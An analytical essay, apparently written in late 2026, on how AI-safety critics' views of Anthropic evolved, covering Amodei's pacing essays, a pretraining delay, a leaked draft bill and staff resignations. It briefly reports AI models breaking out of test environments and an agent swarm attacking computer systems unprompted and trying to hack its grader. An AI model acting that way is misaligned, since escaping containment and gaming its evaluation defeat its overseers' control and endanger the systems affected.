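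The signatories did not promise to slow down. But the statement's request is close to the "off-switch" that MIRI had asked the companies in 2024 to help governments build, so Anthropic's leaders had accepted one of MIRI's milder demands, at least on paper. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed with the comment that he would also like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved, which the statement does not commit them to do.

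### Coxon's resignation

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at the two companies. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon blamed both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. It is hard to say which is worse, though people who understand a danger and believe they should continue anyway are harder to persuade than people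 who could still learn about it.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Some sceptics see such warnings as a way to make the companies' products seem all-powerful, but Coxon insisted that his was not a marketing stunt.

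Two current employees also publicly supported Coxon, which was more unusual. Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that staff really believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Yudkowsky had guessed this in December 2022. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones, and that researchers had only methods that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

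Amodei was less direct. In September, Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares complained, in the essay he published on the day of the share sale, that Amodei had changed the subject by insisting that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. Soares thought the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

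Soares was not sure whether it is acceptable for someone to build a technology that threatens everybody because they think they can do it more safely than their competitors. But he was confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power "to change the circumstances". By this standard, Anthropic can be safer than OpenAI and still fail if it treats the race as beyond its control.

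MIRI and its chief executive, Bourgon, do not appear to have published a reply to either essay Amodei wrote that autumn about slowing down. Soares's essay came out eleven days before the second of these and is about Amodei's conduct more generally. He published it in his own newsletter, so it cannot be taken as the view of Yudkowsky, Bensinger or PauseAI.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The first of Amodei's essays was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026. This time he was clear on the main point, writing that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

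Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He wanted every developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

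Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

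He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He thought studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria, whereas he considered current models an almost endless source of insight. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

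This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants time for research on the models. It is a weaker answer to MIRI, which wanted time for governments to build a system for stopping everyone. That work never depended on how capable the models were. Amodei now says governments need to build some of that system, which would be further along if they had started in 2023.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk and does not belong to MIRI, compared the AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50, when the sensible thing was to stop the car.

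### The draft bill

In October someone leaked a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, considered it stronger in some ways than a bill already under discussion and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than no bill.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of proposals the company had been making for months, that only a few congressional offices had seen it, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. He said some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that when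 a company circulates a bill, everyone understands it as what the company is asking for. Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was offering this bill as late as September.

Cimino's explanation is partly plausible, since drafting a law takes time. But lobbyists did not need new policy language to leave state laws alone.

A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic a frustrating company that can be the best available and still not be good enough. He thought people's opinion of it should depend on how hard they think AI safety is. In his view, if safety mostly requires competence and people who care, Anthropic has some sloppy operations to fix but could probably manage. If it requires much more than that, the outlook is grim for everyone, including Anthropic.

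### What the company's strategy seemed to be

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* at the end of November 2026. He still thought that Anthropic was founded on a sincere belief and that Amodei cared immensely about the world. But he argued that this sincerity made safety principles easier to compromise, because people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.

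Zarkesh used this to explain how the strategy had changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether it should work on capabilities at all. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how much it took to get a decision that might let Anthropic fall behind. His account doesn't depend on anyone having lied, which makes it more believable than some of the other accusations.

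The other essay, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* by the LessWrong user CA23 (2026), appeared the day before Amodei's second essay. CA23 inferred from the company's behaviour that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. In CA23's account, Anthropic will then pause and "burn" its lead, using the months before its rivals catch up for alignment research. After that it will let AI finish improving itself and gamble on a pivotal act, a drastic step that would stop every other developer. This resembles what Raymond Arnold had gathered from employees before the November rally, though Arnold heard nothing about a pivotal act.

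CA23 considered Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but began with six points in its favour. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and Anthropic has one of the very few complete plans for achieving it. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the plan might even be the best one. People today are not especially moral, which could give Anthropic a reason to want power for itself. Its models obviously misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors safer than they would otherwise have been.

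The last point is a concession to much of the race-to-the-top argument, and the one about misbehaviour contradicts any claim that the companies are equally careless. The point about morality is an odd compliment, because many of Anthropic's critics fear a company that accumulates power on the grounds that other people are not good enough.

CA23's first objection is practical. Judging by how close the competition is, CA23 expected Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use up when the time came. If that is right, the careful part of the plan would be very brief.

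### Part 2 and the six weeks

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that American law require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to limit how quickly AI can improve itself, control the pace of frontier development more generally, and let the government block the training or release of any model that presents an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had by then started working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September.

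Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had decided that it needed better security and alignment than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One LessWrong reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

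The headlines were more accurate than in June. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly described a delay. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

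Eli Lifland replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group is separate from MIRI and sympathetic to pacing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. He supported the first three legal requirements and the power to block models, which he preferred to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

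Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei was about China. Amodei seemed to think that the right choices could make the risks very small with little help from an international agreement. Lifland thought it would take many years of slower development to learn how to align superintelligence with confidence, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wanted developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He thought they should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

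The group also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. He had proposed a legal "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve the next ones. Anthropic would adopt a 14-day version on its own as an experiment.

| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
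| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if it keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The last figure is so small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect, and all these numbers are uncertain.

Amodei compared six weeks with the gap between rivals, which gives some idea of what Anthropic is risking, while Lifland asked how much later the danger would arrive. A delay can hurt a company a good deal and still barely help anyone else. But if research continues so smoothly that only a few days of progress are lost, Anthropic may also have given up less than six weeks of its lead.

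Häggström was angrier about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculated that if it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 extra days. He considered this calculation generous. He now thought that 85 kilometres an hour described Amodei's proposal better than 50.

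Häggström objected most to Amodei's position that he would like everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but won't do so alone. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever the others do. He belongs to a camp that calls its position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander had recently written against SURA, and both Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had replied to him.

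Mowshowitz, another sympathetic critic outside MIRI, responded more favorably. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he strongly agreed with Amodei that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. He also agreed that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

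Mowshowitz was not persuaded by the theory of a race to the top. Amodei had admitted that it works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, though he had said in a footnote that it also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safety and the other towards superintelligence. He saw this as a poor trade-off if Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", as he thinks it is, and if Anthropic could get most of the benefit from second place.

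### Moving towards the critics, or borrowing their language

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's theory of change remains the same, and he rejected a pause in the same essay in which he announced a delay. Anthropic has not adopted MIRI's view that everyone must stop, and it does not claim to have.

Amodei has moved on the speed of development, though, and the changes, while small, go beyond borrowed language. In June ControlAI predicted that Anthropic would change little about what it did. Since then the company has let in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals and postponed a major training run, though no accident had forced it to. Amodei has also asked for a law letting the government stop Anthropic from training a model. In the autumn the company circulated a bill that would have overridden many state laws, but he now says states should be free to go further in most areas.

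The delay also fits CA23's account, in which Anthropic always meant to slow down near the end of the race. Because that strategy includes a pause, taking one doesn't show that Anthropic has changed its mind. A pause longer than Anthropic could comfortably sustain would be better evidence of that.

Some evidence should come in January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, so Anthropic could extend it if its security was still not good enough, even if OpenAI had released something better in the meantime. Outsiders will need the evaluators to tell them whether the company met its own standard, so it matters whether Anthropic lets the evaluators publish an unfavorable finding.

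Anthropic could also promise now to wait 60 to 90 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. Like the conditional pause that marchers asked for in March, the promise would put no burden on Anthropic until they agreed. Amodei has said that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, but it isn't obvious that a one-sided public promise is one of them.

The next bill Cimino's team takes to Congress should be easier to judge. Mowshowitz's complaint will be much weaker if the bill contains the speed limit and leaves state laws mostly intact. If the speed limit appears only in Amodei's essays, ControlAI will have been right about their purpose. Lifland would look instead at whether Anthropic uses its influence to pursue an agreement with China, which Amodei still treats as the hardest and least certain part of his plan.

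Critics have reason to wait for such evidence, because in February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that its employees had described as binding. The 14-day wait is weaker than that promise. Amodei calls it an experiment, so Anthropic can abandon it without breaking its word. The temptation to do so will be strongest if a rival releases a better model during the wait.

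## What made the stance change

Anthropic's conduct can't explain the whole change. Critics who no longer trust the company usually cite things it did after it began selling Claude, such as bargaining over California's safety bill or dropping its promise to pause. But Yudkowsky's call for every developer to stop came in March 2023, the month Anthropic first released Claude and long before it dropped that promise.

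Over the same years, MIRI's researchers also lost hope of solving alignment, and the institute began to address governments and the public after years of dealing mostly with researchers and developers. The pause movement also gained activists who had never considered Anthropic an ally. The dates and a comparison with OpenAI help show how much each change mattered.

### MIRI's loss of hope

MIRI's despair predates the 2022 essays that made it famous. In a September 2021 chat that MIRI published, a participant asked Yudkowsky how he would direct other people's research, and he answered that he didn't know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and didn't think hard work alone could fix it. His best suggestion was to prepare for some unforeseen miracle. Anthropic was less than a year old and had no product, so it can hardly have caused this despair.

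Yudkowsky's despair did not make him hostile to Anthropic either, and at first it made him care more about what the company's people were like. His preface to the chat, which speaks kindly of some of Anthropic's leaders, ends "Maybe the horse will sing." The line comes from an old story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year and the horse might even learn. Someone hoping for a reprieve has good reason to value developers who might hold back for a year.

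Over the next eighteen months he changed his mind about politics. In the chat he had feared that opportunistic officials would use public alarm about AI to argue that "We must have Our AGI first". By March 2023 he was asking those officials to stop everyone, because ordinary people had reacted more sensibly than he expected. In January 2024 Bourgon gave two reasons for moving MIRI's effort to policy: a loss of hope, which was mostly not new, and new interest from politicians and the public.

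Anthropic did little in those eighteen months to cause the change. It raised money, did not release its first model for most of a year, and had no alignment plan that MIRI knew of. MIRI started asking Anthropic and everyone else to stop mainly because it had come to think governments might listen.

### The same people, years apart

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger have each judged Anthropic more than once, but they were rarely answering the same question.

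| Speaker | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | Who might hold back with a dangerous system? | DeepMind, and maybe Anthropic, but others would soon catch up |
| Yudkowsky | Later remark to the press | Are some companies' people better than others? | Some of Anthropic's are, but the law should treat every company alike |
| Yudkowsky | February 2026 | Did Anthropic betray him by rewriting the RSP? | No, because he had never believed in it |
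| Soares | 2023 | Which company wrote the best safety policy? | Anthropic, narrowly, though it still got an F |
| Soares | 2025, with Yudkowsky | Has any company presented a rigorous plan for superintelligence? | No |
| Soares | November 2026 | Does Anthropic act as its leaders' own fears require? | No |
| Bensinger | 2022 | Does Anthropic have an alignment plan? | Apparently not, and it should write one |
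| Bensinger | 2024 | Does Jack Clark tell the public how soon the danger may come? | No |
| Bensinger | Spring 2026 | Would a stranger learn the danger from Anthropic's typical statement? | No |

Yudkowsky comes closest to having answered the same question twice, since he was asked about the character of Anthropic's people both in 2021 and at the time of the later remark. His opinion of them barely changed, but he stopped thinking that their character mattered much. People who want a law covering all developers don't need to know which ones are decent, as they would if they expected the developers to settle things among themselves.

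In his 2023 review for MIRI, Soares said that a company's actual behaviour is what matters, whatever it has written down for governments. He had little of Anthropic's behaviour to judge then, but a great deal by 2026. In 2023 he already wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards AGI, and thought the research community should put its money into other things, such as improving human intelligence, so he would have given Anthropic an F however well it kept its promises. But Anthropic could have avoided his 2026 complaint, that it falls short of its own leaders' beliefs.

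Rob Bensinger's tone changed much more than his standard for candor. In 2022 he hoped in a footnote that MIRI was completely wrong to think Anthropic had no plan, and in 2026 he accused the company of lying. But under the 2022 challenge Bensinger, who appears to have written MIRI's replies, was already arguing that people worried about AI should say what they really think in public, with "tip-toeing less; blurting more". He has since held Clark and then Amodei to the same rule.

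He partly explained the change of tone in 2026, writing that people had held many milder conversations about these problems over the years, but these had not led to the reckoning or change of course he would have expected. He had hoped harsher words would wake up some people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, though he admitted this might have been the wrong tactic. He also said his criticisms were all compatible with Anthropic having some chance of solving alignment.

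If Bensinger's case against Anthropic doesn't depend on MIRI's pessimism, then that pessimism doesn't explain it well. Anthropic's conduct explains it better, since he wrote within months of the company's decision to drop its pause commitment and named that decision among his reasons.

### Whether critics hardened towards OpenAI too

Anthropic's own actions would explain less of the change if critics had turned against OpenAI at the same time and to the same degree. Critics demanded that both companies stop at the same time, in the spring of 2023, but they have blamed the two less evenly over the years.

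Yudkowsky was already so harsh about OpenAI's launch in 2021 that he could hardly have become harsher about the company. When he praised its plan in December 2022, he was only glad to see it in writing. He had always thought the plan was bad, and he attacked it in TIME three months later. The pause groups also targeted OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, before Anthropic. PauseAI started with Microsoft in 2023, and StopAI protesters had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors before Reichstadter sat down outside Anthropic in 2025.

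Critics began with a higher opinion of Anthropic than of OpenAI, so their opinion of Anthropic had further to fall. Their recent bitterness towards it has been about things that its rivals also did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some companies now made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". On its measure of preparation for existential risk, no company scored above a D+ and six of the nine got an F.

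Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic still came first in the same index, with a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Yet Anthropic lost more supporters over its retreat than the others did. Few people felt betrayed by Meta, because few had believed it. Anthropic's conduct explains when its critics became angry, but their earlier expectations help explain why they were angrier with Anthropic than with companies that did the same.

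Some critics go further and think the problem lies in the role Anthropic plays. In a LessWrong discussion of a 2025 essay by Amodei, one commenter argued that Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI because it gives people who care about extinction the strongest reason to sell out. The commenter added that OpenAI was the worst company in this respect when the Amodeis and Christiano worked there and Karnofsky sat on its board. On this view, whichever company the safety community favours most will attract the charge.

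Another commenter in the discussion guessed at how much harm Anthropic does compared with other AI companies. If an average AI company does 100 units of harm for each dollar it spends, this person's median guess for Anthropic was 75. But the commenter also saw a significant chance, though less than even, that Anthropic would do the most harm of all, because a larger but still inadequate safety effort could reassure people and so prevent good regulation. Someone who reasons this way can think both that Anthropic is better than its rivals and that it may be the most harmful, and can move between the two opinions without learning anything new about the company.

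### MIRI's early doubts about OpenAI

Bensinger, by contrast, says MIRI hardly changed. He dates its scepticism to OpenAI's early days, when people privately pressed MIRI to support the company. He recalls, somewhat sarcastically, how good OpenAI could be made to look to anyone who judged it against a baseline of zero. It was a nonprofit whose founders were openly alarmed about extinction, and it was short of cash, so worried donors had a chance to buy seats on its board.

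MIRI had sounded quite different in public. Soares announced the new company in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) and wrote that he had been talking to Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, and looked forward to working with them. He was excited to see OpenAI "joining the space" and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research as well as capabilities research.

In November 2021 he struck out the sentence about his optimism and added a correction. As far as he could remember, he had felt some cautious optimism in 2015 "plus a bunch of pessimism", but had expressed only the optimism. He also worried that readers might think he had been hoping for capabilities research. He had meant that OpenAI would mainly do capabilities research but might also do a good amount of alignment research.

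This is the nearest thing to a formal retrospective that MIRI has published on its early view of an AI company. It partly supports Bensinger's memory, since Soares had doubts and left them out. But Soares wrote the correction from memory six years later, when OpenAI's reputation at MIRI was very low, and he did not mention anyone urging MIRI to support the company, a claim for which Bensinger is the only source.

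As in 2015, the hopeful sentence MIRI published about a new developer gave only part of its author's opinion. Yudkowsky's kind remark about Anthropic came from the preface he added at Critch's prompting, and in the 2021 chat itself he was unenthusiastic about the company. The goodwill that MIRI later seemed to lose was therefore weaker than the remark suggests.

In December 2022 MIRI's side called the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI a mistake but did not say the same about Anthropic. By 2026 Bensinger was explicitly applying that lesson to Anthropic, and would not commit to saying it was even slightly better than OpenAI. Another critic told Anthropic's employees that OpenAI had once hired many talented people because it was a nonprofit, and that Anthropic was now doing the same by talking about safety.

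Alexander had blamed MIRI for helping to start the race. Bensinger thinks the story that MIRI set off the AI boom is a myth that people repeat because it is funny and suits Altman. He doubts that MIRI brought advanced AI closer on balance, and says the need to avoid doing so has been one of the most annoying constraints on everything he has written in his thirteen years there. He is defending his own employer's record, so his account of MIRI's steady scepticism deserves some caution too.

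### A larger audience

MIRI has changed its audience before. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI held public conferences called the Singularity Summits every year from 2006 to 2012. It then sold the summits and, from 2013, shifted effort from outreach to mathematical research. For the next ten years it mainly needed to persuade researchers, donors and developers.

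MIRI dealt with the developers partly in private. It said in 2022 that it had sent DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic many drafts over the years and expected to send many more. This gave it reason to be courteous and to notice which company's staff replied. It had less reason to do either once it began trying to convince governments to stop every developer.

This explains some of the change in emphasis, but not why anyone at MIRI became angrier with Anthropic in particular. When Soares ranked the companies in 2023, he was writing about a government summit, and he still put Anthropic first. Bensinger's harshest words came in 2026, in an argument with effective altruists, whom MIRI had been talking to all along.

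The wider public's interest is easier to measure, though only roughly. Fortune (2026) compared three resignation posts on X. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and 6.1 million people or accounts viewed his post. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and his post got about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's September 2026 post passed 100 million views within days.

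Sharma and Coxon left Anthropic seven months apart, and more than the audience changed in between. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments over the summer, and in the week before Coxon's post OpenAI had shown capabilities so dramatic that its leaders spoke of AGI. Coxon's accusation was also plainer than Sharma's, and colleagues still at Anthropic backed him up. Fortune's writer thought the argument's reach and the political mood were new, but that the argument was not obviously so.

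A warning that reached 100 million people in the autumn of 2026 probably created much of the impression that the safety world had just turned on Anthropic, when that opinion was long-standing. The warning's reach doesn't explain Coxon's own decision to leave.

### New critics and old friends

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics never changed their minds about it. Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 with a demand that made no exception for well-meaning developers, and StopAI opposes building human-level AI at all. As such groups grow and reporters quote them more often, the movement sounds more hostile even if no member's views have changed.

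PauseAI organisers are not always as hostile to Anthropic in person. One LessWrong reader doubted that slowing Anthropic alone would help and said so to some of them, expecting an argument. The organisers agreed, and said they were working for slowdowns that a neutral party such as a government would enforce on everyone.

The new arrivals also don't explain why people who once trusted the company changed their view of it. Nolan writes that for most of its history Anthropic counted safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies, and that some prominent ones broke with it openly in the months before its shares went on sale. Coxon and Zarkesh had worked there, Arnold had spent years trying to deal with the company on its merits, and Gwern had shared ideas with it. Their complaints are mostly about particular things Anthropic did or became, as one would expect if its conduct had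 changed their minds. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew, so some of these critics may have been reacting to a real change inside it.

MIRI may also have become more critical without anybody there changing their mind. People who found Anthropic's strategy reasonable could go and work for it, as Hubinger did when he left MIRI, and as Karnofsky did later, so those who stayed outside were, on average, the ones who liked it less. Hubinger's own view has shifted a little, from cautious approval of the strategy around the time he left MIRI to writing in September 2026 that Anthropic was "trying its best" but still lacked a plan for superintelligence.

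### Where the record runs out

Few of these people have explained publicly how their opinion of Anthropic changed. Yudkowsky does not seem to have said whether he still believes that its leaders would rather coordinate than destroy the world. When the RSP changed, he wrote about his cynicism towards the policy, but the policy did not exist in 2021. Pause organisers seem to have published nothing comparable to Soares's correction. It would be particularly useful to know what Elmore thought of Anthropic before she founded PauseAI US, because that would show whether she became disappointed with the company or opposed it from the start. The researchers Adler described are anonymous, so nobody can check what they thought in 2021.

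Jaan Tallinn has been more open than most. Semafor reported in April 2023 that he had offered to fund safety research at OpenAI and had met Amodei there regularly, but never invested in the company. When he heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him immediately. Semafor described Tallinn as ambivalent and reported in its headline that he thought he had failed. Anthropic had been selling Claude for only about a month by then, so his doubts had little to do with its later conduct.

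It would help to know what Soares and Yudkowsky advised when Tallinn consulted them about investing in Anthropic. If they told him not to invest, MIRI had already learned its lesson from OpenAI by 2021 but had not said so publicly. If they encouraged him, their opinion of Anthropic has changed much more than Bensinger's history indicates.
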